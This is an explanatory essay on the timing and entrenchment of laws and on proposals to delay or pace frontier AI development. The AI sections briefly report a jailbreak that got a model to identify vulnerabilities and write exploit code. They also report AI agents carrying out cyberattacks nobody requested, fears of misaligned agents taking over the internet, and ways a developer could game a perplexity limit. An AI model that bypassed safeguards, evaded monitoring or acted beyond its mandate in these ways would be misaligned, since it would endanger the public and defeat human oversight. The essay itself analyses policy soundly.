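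The timing of a law also affects who gains and who loses from it. If a legislature cuts taxes this year and postpones the matching spending cuts for ten years, today's taxpayers gain at the expense of people who will need the services later. A compulsory delay can therefore favour one group over another even if it doesn't improve the decision.

Luppi and Parisi (2009) replied in *Optimal Timing of Legal Intervention*. Parisi and other colleagues had already modelled the timing of laws in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, which treats a new law as an investment, much as Arrow and Fisher treated building on land. The law may prove ineffective or become obsolete, so postponing it can be worthwhile even though the public loses the benefits in the meantime. In this model, waiting has value even for calm and selfless lawmakers, whom Gersen and Posner's argument would leave free to act. Lawmakers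 who learn by putting a law into effect have less reason to wait in this model, like the planner in Gans's model of AI adoption.

A legislature can also pass a law now that takes effect much later. In *Make Me Democratic, But Not Yet*, Herz-Roiphe and Grewal (2015) call a constitutional provision of this kind a "sunrise amendment" and argue that it encourages legislators to vote less selfishly. In *Legislative sunrises*, Fagan and Levmore (2017) give the example of creating federal judgeships that begin after the next presidential election, so that neither party knows when it votes who will fill them. They think most good laws should take effect immediately or after a short transition. Herz-Roiphe and Grewal acknowledge that sunrise amendments strengthen the old objection that constitutions bind later majorities to other people's choices.

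Fagan (2016), in *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules*, proposes laws that take effect only if a specified event occurs. For example, a carbon tax could start when average temperatures pass a threshold, so people who doubt climate change could agree to a tax they never expect to pay. A legislature could similarly write an AI rule that applies once models reach a certain capability. Until then, companies could carry on as before, so the rule would not prevent an irreversible harm that arrives with the capability.

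### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, identified 792 constitutions that independent countries adopted between 1789 and 2006. By 2006, countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. The average lifespan was 17 years, and only 19% were expected to last 50 years. The average was about 10 years in Africa, 12 in Latin America and 32 in Western Europe.

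Their explanation starts with a president or prime minister who wants to do something the constitution forbids, often during a war or an economic crisis. The leader can back down, get the constitution amended or reinterpreted, or replace it. If amendment is easy, a leader who won't back down has less reason to replace the whole document. Several Latin American presidents, including those of Brazil and Argentina, got amendments that let them run again. In Venezuela, where the legislature stood in the way of an amendment, Hugo Chávez oversaw the writing of a new constitution that extended the presidential term. A flexible constitution may last longer because leaders can amend it instead of replacing it, so a long life doesn't prove that it restrained anyone.

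Elkins and colleagues measured flexibility by estimating how much each feature of the amendment procedure, such as the number of bodies involved or the size of the majority required, changed the chance of an amendment in a given year. They controlled for coups, wealth and other conditions, then predicted how often an otherwise average country would amend its constitution under each procedure. A simple count of amendments would be a poor measure of flexibility because turbulent countries may both amend and replace their constitutions often.

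A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years. A constitution one standard deviation harder to amend than average had a 13% chance. These figures correspond to average replacement risks of about 0.7% and 4% a year. Giving a court the power to review whether laws are constitutional cut the yearly risk by about 43%, perhaps because judges can adapt an old text by reinterpreting it.

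In their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the same researchers found that flexibility helps constitutions last only up to a point. According to Friedman's summary in *The Endurance of State Constitutions* (2014), they reason that a constitution that is too easy to change no longer sets stable limits on ordinary politics. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, disputes this finding. He points out that the risk of replacement starts rising in the middle of their flexibility range, not at the extreme, and suspects that dictatorships explain part of the pattern.

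The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that Ginsburg and Melton attribute the long life of Norway's 1814 constitution to how easy it is to change. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years. Norway makes every amendment wait for an election, so a compulsory wait doesn't have to make a constitution rigid, because a change with wide support still passes a few years later.

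The US Constitution has lasted even longer, though it is very hard to amend. Elkins, in *The Bases of Longevity in the U.S. Constitution*, attributes this partly to its brevity, because it sets out a framework and leaves the details to others. In the 2007 data, however, longer constitutions generally lasted slightly longer.

### Whether the amendment rule matters

Ginsburg and Melton, who co-wrote the lifespan study, later questioned whether formal procedures affect amendment at all. Their 2014 paper, *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, examined 790 constitutions and found that a country's "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, predicted how often it amended its constitution better than its formal procedure did. They measured this culture by how often the country had amended its previous constitution.

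Political habits clearly affect how often constitutions change. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, point to Britain, where an ordinary majority in Parliament can change any constitutional rule but politicians hold back. India and Spain have similarly flexible rules, yet India amends its constitution more than ten times as often. Past amendments are a weak measure of attitudes, though. By that measure, the United States has a culture opposed to amendment, because the states never amended its previous constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But the Articles required the consent of all 13 state legislatures, a formal rule that would explain the lack of amendments by itself.

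Tsebelis's main statistical objection is that adding a country's amendment rate under its previous constitution to the analysis can hide some of the effect of its amendment procedure. If the country kept that procedure when it replaced its constitution, the old rate already reflects it. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, used separate measures of national culture in 54 countries. They found that individualistic and long-term-oriented societies amend their constitutions more often, and that societies that avoid uncertainty do so less often. Those measures are limited because they come from surveys of IBM employees in the 1960s and 1970s.

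Researchers also disagree about which constitutions are hard to amend. Some measure the size of the majority required, others count the bodies that must agree, and few combine the two in the same way. Rafael La Porta and colleagues give one point for each of several hurdles. Tsebelis adds up the share of votes required in each body, with small adjustments for details such as quorums. The two methods give different rankings for the same procedures.

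| Procedure | La Porta's points | Tsebelis's index |
|---|---|---|
| Three-fifths of a single chamber | 1 | 0.60 |
| Two-thirds of a single chamber | 2 | 0.67 |
| Simple majority, an election, then another simple majority | 2 | 1.00 |
| Simple majority, then a referendum | 2 | 1.00 |
| Two-thirds of a single chamber, then a referendum | 3 | 1.17 |

Ginsburg and Melton compared several published scales of how hard constitutions are to amend and found that only three pairs had a correlation above 0.5. La Porta counts a single two-thirds vote in a chamber as equal in difficulty to two ordinary votes with an election between them, while Tsebelis counts the two-thirds vote as much easier. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* describes one ranking that tied Germany with the United States as the hardest to amend. Tsebelis scores Germany's difficulty slightly below the average for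 democracies, and Germany has amended its constitution more than 60 times since 1949.

Using this index, Tsebelis compared 94 democracies and found that those with more rigid constitutions amended them less often. The link is modest, as the coefficient he reports implies that rigidity accounts for about 11% of the differences in how often countries amend. It is clearer for important amendments, which he identified by asking experts on each country to rate them. Countries with rigid constitutions consistently amended them rarely, while those with flexible ones varied widely. A flexible procedure allows change but doesn't cause it, so much of the variation could still come from the habits Ginsburg and Melton describe.

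### What these comparisons can't establish

The people who write a constitution also choose its amendment procedure. They may choose a flexible one because they already trust each other, and that trust, rather than the flexibility, could be why the constitution lasts. The handgun studies dealt with a similar problem by comparing states before and after they changed their laws. Researchers can seldom do this with constitutions, because only three of Tsebelis's 94 democracies (Britain, Taiwan and Turkey) changed their amendment rules during the period he studied.

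Comparing periods can be misleading too. Blokker's *Constitutional Challenges, Reform, and Acceleration* cites research showing that amendment has become more frequent since the 1950s, and Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions adopted since 1945 are more likely to be short-lived. Someone who looked only at these trends might conclude that amendment shortens a constitution's life, the opposite of what the comparison between countries suggests.

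A constitution's long life doesn't show that it is good. Countries whose constitutions had lasted more than 17 years received about four times as much foreign investment as the others, but Elkins and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove longevity caused the investment. Investors may prefer rich and peaceful countries, which also tend to keep their constitutions. The data also leave out harmful amendments that nobody proposed because the procedure was too hard.

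### Prohibition

Supermajorities and delays do little to stop a mistake that most politicians share. The Eighteenth Amendment, which banned making and selling alcohol in the United States, met every requirement for amending the US Constitution. Two-thirds of each house of Congress approved it in December 1917, and three-quarters of the states had ratified it 13 months later. Its text also delayed the ban until a year after ratification. The war helped it pass, but campaigners had spent decades working up from local restrictions to state bans and federal laws.

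Prohibition encouraged smuggling and organised crime, and people continued to drink. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had sponsored the amendment, said it had as much chance of repeal as a hummingbird had of flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Yet Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, and the states ratified it in less than ten months. Congress sent the question to specially elected state conventions instead of state legislatures, some of which might have favoured the ban.

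Entrenchment probably accounts for only part of the nearly 14 years that Prohibition lasted. As late as 1929, Congress raised the maximum sentence for a first offence to five years, so it would not have repealed the ban then even if an ordinary majority had been enough. Entrenchment may still have prolonged the ban by convincing opponents that repeal was hopeless.

### Hungary after 2010

In April 2010 Fidesz and a small allied party won 53% of the party-list vote in Hungary and 263 of the 386 seats in parliament, five more than the two-thirds majority they needed to amend the constitution. An earlier parliament had tried to prevent one side from writing a new constitution alone by requiring four-fifths of members to approve the drafting procedure. But a two-thirds vote could delete that requirement, and the new majority deleted it within months.

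Hungary's parliament received the draft of a new constitution in mid-March 2011 and passed it on 18 April, without a referendum. The constitution took effect in January 2012, and by March 2013 parliament had amended it four times. The fourth amendment restored provisions that the Constitutional Court had struck down. Parliament also passed many "cardinal laws" on subjects such as elections and the courts. A later parliament can change these laws only with a two-thirds vote. The two-thirds rule, which had not slowed Fidesz, would now slow any successor with a smaller majority.

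Hungary's old procedure would score about 0.67 on Tsebelis's index, below the average of 0.88 for democracies, because only one chamber had to agree. But the index doesn't measure how easily a party might win two-thirds of the seats with 53% of the vote. ConstitutionNet's *Requirements for Constitutional Amendments* makes the same point about South Africa, where a threshold that is hard to reach elsewhere has been fairly easy to reach.

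A Swedish-style rule, which requires an election between two votes on a constitutional change, might only have delayed Fidesz's new constitution by three years. Fidesz won a two-thirds majority again in 2014, by a single seat and with 45% of the party-list vote. But it won that election under rules it had written in 2011. Such a rule is a weak protection if the majority can rewrite the electoral law before the election.

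### When the formal route closes

An American amendment fails if 13 of the 50 states refuse to ratify it. Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments* reports Justice Antonin Scalia's calculation that less than 2% of the population could therefore block one. In the 2020 census, the 13 smallest states had about 4.4% of the population, so bare majorities in those states would make up about 2.2% of the national population, close to Scalia's figure. Even fewer people can block an ordinary bill, and a later section describes one senator blocking an AI bill.

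No amendment that Congress has proposed since 1971 became part of the US Constitution by its original deadline, but the country has changed its constitutional law in other ways. In 1972 Congress proposed the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have banned discrimination by sex, but it was three states short of ratification when its extended deadline passed in 1982. During the 1970s, however, the Supreme Court began using an amendment from 1868 to strike down laws that treated men and women differently. Contiades and Fotiadou cite the legal scholar David Strauss, who even wrote of the "irrelevance" of constitutional amendments there.

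Presidents have also gained power without an amendment. Only Congress can declare war, and it last did so in 1942, but presidents have since fought several large wars. The first, in Korea, began without a vote in Congress to authorize it. Presidents have also made many international agreements without seeking the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. These practices replace prior approval with control after the fact, because a president acts first and leaves Congress or the courts to object.

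Informal change is faster than amendment but less secure. Five Supreme Court justices can create a right that a later majority removes, as happened with abortion in 2022. *Judicial Review and Democratic Renewal* (2025) describes a dispute over whether reformers should accept that risk. David Sloss wants the Court to reinterpret the Constitution so that Congress can better control concentrated private power, whereas Deborah Pearlstein thinks some reforms may need a formal amendment. Informal change may also be getting harder. *The Unbound Constitution Reconsidered* (2026) discusses Stephen Skowronek's argument that the expansion of democracy in the late 20th century may have ended the constitutional system's ability to reorganise itself successfully.

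### Limits on power and technical standards

Entrenchment does the least harm when a rule will stay suitable for a long time. If a rule becomes outdated after an average of A years, and lawmakers then take an average of F years to replace it, the country spends F/(A + F) of the time under an outdated rule over the long run. In the table, F is assumed to be two years for an ordinary law and ten for an entrenched one.

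| Type of rule | Ordinary law | Entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on power, suitable for 100 years | 2% | 9% |
| Technical standard, suitable for 3 years | 40% | 77% |

Entrenching the limit on power adds 7 percentage points to the share of time spent under an outdated rule, which may be worth accepting to stop a government from removing the limit. Entrenching the technical standard adds 37 points. An entrenched limit on power makes the government wait before it can act more freely, whereas an entrenched safety standard makes the regulator wait before it can respond to a new danger, while companies need only meet the old standard.

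Elkins and colleagues argue that a rigid constitution may work well when technology changes slowly but badly when it changes fast. Their example of a constitution going out of date is Germany's of 1871, which devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs. One remedy is to schedule regular reviews, as New Hampshire's constitution of 1784 did by providing for a new convention every seven years. Friedman includes this provision among the features that may have helped the constitution last, though he calls his study anecdotal. Voters turned down new conventions for decades after 1791, so a scheduled review need not lead to constant change.

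Another remedy is to entrench a principle and leave the details to ordinary law. The Eighteenth Amendment banned "intoxicating" drinks without defining them, and Congress set the limit at 0.5% alcohol. In the spring of 1933, months before repeal, Congress legalised 3.2% beer by changing the definition. A legislature could similarly entrench a duty to test powerful AI models before release and let an agency choose the tests. The agency could update the tests as the technology changes, but it could also make the duty meaningless by choosing easy ones.

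## AI developers who waited, and proposals to make all of them wait

Most delays in AI so far have happened because developers chose to hold a model back, not because a law required it. The table lists three delays and one request for a pause that no company followed.

| Episode | Who imposed the wait | How long it lasted | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI, on itself | Nearly nine months | Other researchers built and published a copy |
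| Pause letter, 2023 | Nobody | No wait | Kept developing new models |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic, on itself | About two months, until a version with stronger safeguards went on sale | OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | The US Commerce Department | 19 days | Kept selling models that, by Anthropic's account, could find the same flaws |

### GPT-2 and the pause letter

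OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, researchers at Cornell University found that readers thought text from the larger versions slightly more credible. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, which it considered too low to rely on alone. It found no strong evidence of misuse.

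In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Anyone could therefore download a similar model for about the last ten weeks of OpenAI's hold. The hold still gave outside researchers time to study the smaller versions, but it could not have kept the technology scarce for much longer.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with AI risk, published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. No leading developer agreed to pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 yet, but the company had not changed its schedule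 in response to the letter.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the idea made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known how to use the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in sophisticated ways, so he compares studying their safety to studying human psychology in bacteria. This is a good argument about laboratory research but a weaker one about institutions, because the letter also asked developers to write shared safety rules and governments to build oversight, and neither task required a dangerous model. More than three years later, employees of the leading companies were still asking for such measures.

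### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not make it generally available, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had equally capable tools.

Anthropic also used the time to build safeguards. In the month before the public launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company, government testers and private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners.

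The hold achieved more than OpenAI's because people outside the company could make repairs while it lasted. Organisations outside the programme benefited less because they could not use the model to search their own software for flaws. A hold on release also does not stop a developer from using a model for its own research, which matters if the concern is AI helping to build stronger AI.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

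On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

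Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter that gave no details of the danger. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and had got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models. GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and an older Claude model all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

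If those tests are right, the order protected very few people, because an attacker could have used a rival's product instead. This is the case in the earlier worked example where the rival is certain to release. But the tests are Anthropic's own, though the company says it reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon.

During the 19 days, Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones), which stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

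The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). His wording suggests approval before release, although Anthropic had already released the model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

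Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. An agreed scale might have shortened the June dispute, because the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same.

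### What one case can show

These episodes show that a company can keep its best model off the market and that a government can take one off the market overnight. They are much weaker evidence of how much harm the waits prevented, because nobody saw what would have happened with the same model without a wait.

Suppose that delaying a model's release cuts the chance of serious misuse from 10% to 5%. There would then be no serious misuse 95% of the time after a delay, compared with 90% if delays had no effect. Because these odds are so close, the lack of serious misuse after GPT-2's release is only weak evidence for or against OpenAI's caution.

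The public record is also skewed toward holds that companies announced, since a company that quietly shelved a model or delayed it by a month may have left no trace. Developers wrote most of the accounts of what they learned, and they look better if the wait was useful or if the government's order was unnecessary. The episodes are better evidence on practical questions, such as how soon somebody can copy a model or whether a company can check its users' nationality.

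### Asking for the means to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The statement warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. It asks the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research.

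The signatories wanted the option to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They gave competitive pressure on each company and country as the reason for not acting alone, as in the race models. Preparing early has option value, because developing a way to verify a slowdown requires giving up little compared with slowing down, and may be impossible to do in a hurry. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, added in a personal comment that the plan works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse.

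The signatures show that the worry is common among people who build these systems, including some who would lose money if development slowed. But the signatories selected themselves, so their views may not represent those of most employees.

### Testing with the power to block a release

In his June essay, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it) for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

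The proposal would make the developer wait only for evidence on a fixed list of four questions. It might work much like an FDA review if the tests are good enough. It leaves out effects on schools and politics, which are harder to test. Of the four questions, loss of control is the hardest to test, because a test would have to predict how a model behaves when it is more powerful or less closely watched than it was during the test.

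Amodei also wanted limits on the government's power, including protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Fable 5 order, which came the same month, shows why he wanted them. Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that recalling models on that standard would essentially halt all new releases industry-wide. The company still said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

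In the same essay, Amodei asks for faster approval of the things AI helps to invent. He says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation, and suggests that AI simulation could replace some animal tests and some control groups in trials. Like the surrogate endpoints that proved unreliable for cancer drugs, a simulation is a substitute for observing patients, so regulators would need to check its predictions against real trials before relying on it.

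### From testing to pacing

By September Amodei thought testing before release was not enough. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building the next generation. Anthropic calls the end point of this trend recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached that point, but that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Amodei's other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a group of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

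He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Training would continue throughout, but slowly enough for companies to make their models safe and for outsiders to confirm it.

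Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies spend the time on alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend). He argues that current models, unlike those of 2023, are dangerous enough to be informative. This is an argument for saving the delay until late, but in Gan's calculations it held only under some assumptions.

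### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei thinks embedded evaluators would make any promise to slow down verifiable. Anthropic committed to embedding them without waiting for other companies. In October 2026 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A White House accord on advanced AI has encouraged similar steps across the industry.

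METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and the agreement allowed it to say that this evidence had been removed and to list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of information is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

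Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. The concern is legitimate, because evidence about how quickly a company is improving its models can also reveal how it does so. Publishing that evidence could speed up the rivals that pacing is meant to slow. A government inspector who could read everything and publish little would avoid the problem, but the public would have to trust the inspector.

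The AI agreements also lack the enforcement power behind bank supervision, which Amodei gives as a precedent. Bank examiners work for regulators who can order a bank to change course, whereas METR's employees have no power to stop a training run, and Anthropic gave them access voluntarily. Even with that power, supervisors noticed many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems without forcing it to fix them, and 31 of their findings were unresolved when it failed in 2023.

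### What a speed limit would have to measure

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Any speed limit requires a way to measure the speed of AI development, and nobody has a good one yet.

| Possible measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
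|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How much calculation went into a model | Developers keep getting more from the same amount |
| Pretraining loss | How well a model predicts text after its first stage of training | Misses gains from later training |
| Capability tests | What the finished model can do | Models outgrow the tests |
| AI's share of research | How close AI is to building its successor | Small errors matter a great deal |
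| Division of computing power | How much effort goes into stronger models | Companies can mislabel their work |

Governments have mostly relied on compute because it is easy to count. California's SB 53, a 2025 AI transparency law that Anthropic supported, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less. A test required only above a compute threshold, as in Amodei's June proposal, could therefore miss the models it was meant for.

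The same figure worries people who hope to verify an international slowdown by watching large data centres. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that smaller centres nobody monitors may soon be able to train dangerous models, if they can't already. Another user replied that Kaplan's figure covers most Claude models but not all, so the strongest may have used more.

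Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed measuring a model's predictions instead. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If it gave probability pᵢ to the piece that actually came next at step i, then over n steps

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ  and  perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave the right continuation a probability of 1/2 at one step and 1/8 at the next would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Better models have lower perplexity.

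Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. If a limit had been set 0.05 below the loss of the best current model, developers would have taken more than two years to reach it at the old rate but less than four months at the new one, which is far less time than a legislature usually needs to pass a law.

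Pachocki wants developers to set common limits on perplexity and other measures, and to promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. A company could move on as soon as it met the standard, but not before, however long it had waited. This is a better design than a fixed pause if the wait is meant to produce evidence, but it depends on someone defining the standard.

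Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good results on tasks like writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to progress. Companies can also change the measured loss through their choices about training and testing. Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

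Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how easily a developer could cheat such a limit. A very capable model that never wrote the letter Z would give zero probability to any word containing it, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods during the limit and use them all when the limit ended, the same problem as stored-up computing power. The researchers think post-training alone might be enough to turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers. They still favour a limit on perplexity, because even a flawed standard would slow development somewhat and companies could improve it.

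AI's share of research is the measurement closest to what a limit on self-improvement would restrict. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report it, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. If AI does a share *a* of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. That is ten times as fast at a share of 90% and twenty times at 95%, so an error of five percentage points could hide a doubling in speed. In practice, research would be slower than this because experiments would still have to wait for computers.

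A regulator could limit the effort companies put into AI progress instead of measuring the progress itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes requiring companies to log all their computing, classify it by purpose, publish the totals perhaps every two weeks, and let an auditor check them. In its example, a company that is pacing uses 20% of its computing power to improve capabilities, compared with about 66% for one that isn't. Dean and Larsen say that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

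To hold a company's effort constant, though, a regulator would have to keep lowering the permitted share of computing power. If the company's total computing power quadruples each year, as in Gan's scenario, 20% of it will match today's 66% in about ten months. The company would still be slower than without the limit.

### Getting rivals to agree

Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, even if their motive is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price because it thought low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a belief that competition was dangerous could not justify an agreement to restrict it. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Congress could grant an exemption, as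 it has for certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors under the Defense Production Act.

A company may legally slow down on its own, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something each laboratory could adopt individually. But companies that stay within the law by acting separately can't rely on one another to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company holds back because it expects its rivals to see what it does and respond, so public measurements could provide some of what a signed agreement would.

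A slowdown that includes China would be harder to arrange. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls, and he presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. The Chinese government has little reason to accept a slowdown on those terms, since it would be agreeing to stay behind. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but it does not limit the pace of development in either country.

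If China does not take part, the American lead limits how much time a slowdown can gain. Suppose that the lead is six months, the middle of the AI Futures Project's estimate, and that American companies go at half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The two sides would be level after a year, and the Americans would have delayed their own progress by six months. If the Americans went more slowly, they would reach the same six-month delay sooner. A leader could gain more time if its rivals depended on copying it, since the rivals would slow down too, but Amodei's year or two probably requires either Chinese cooperation or a larger lead.

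### Who gains from a slower frontier

Critics suspect that leading companies want rules that protect their position. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this. The Decoder reports that Anthropic filed a draft for a stock-market listing in early June, shortly before Amodei's essay on mandatory testing. A wish to look responsible to investors doesn't make an argument wrong, but it is a reason to check who would benefit from each proposal.

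A common ceiling on capability hurts the leader, which has to stop while its competitors catch up, but a common speed limit helps it by lengthening its lead. If every company progresses at half speed, a lead of six months becomes a lead of twelve. Mandatory testing also favours large companies, because a test that costs the same for everyone takes a larger share of a small company's budget. Amodei's compute threshold would spare many small developers, though not if it were lowered to catch models that need less computing power.

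Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which responsible practices attract employees and customers, and rivals copy them. Recent events give this some support. OpenAI admitted embedded assessors about two months after Anthropic promised to, and Anthropic published its loss figures 12 days after OpenAI did. In both cases, companies copied a form of openness, but no company has yet copied another in slowing its research, which would be a much greater sacrifice.

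Slowing frontier AI development would also delay its benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, still argues for pacing because he thinks progress would seem fast anyway. None of the proposals estimates how much later cures for other diseases would come, which patients might reasonably want to know.

Others think that the plan is too weak or will come too late. In September Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet. In November he offered an early outline of legislation. His own proposals have gone out of date quickly. In June he warned that asking for more than testing would get ahead of the evidence, but by September he wanted companies to slow down, so a law that matched his June essay would have lacked what he soon considered essential. Larsen and colleagues want limits on development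 now, without waiting for better measures. Someone would need to decide whether a company had exceeded those limits, and Pachocki's proposal does not name anyone.

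## AI rules that arrived after the technology

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. EU governments and the European Parliament then had to agree on the text, and the act's duties start in stages to give companies time to prepare.

| Date | Step in the AI Act | AI released around that time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the act | GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant |
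| December 2022 | National governments agree their position | ChatGPT |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | GPT-4 |
| May 2024 | Governments give final approval | GPT-4o |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses begin | DeepSeek-R1 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | GPT-5 |
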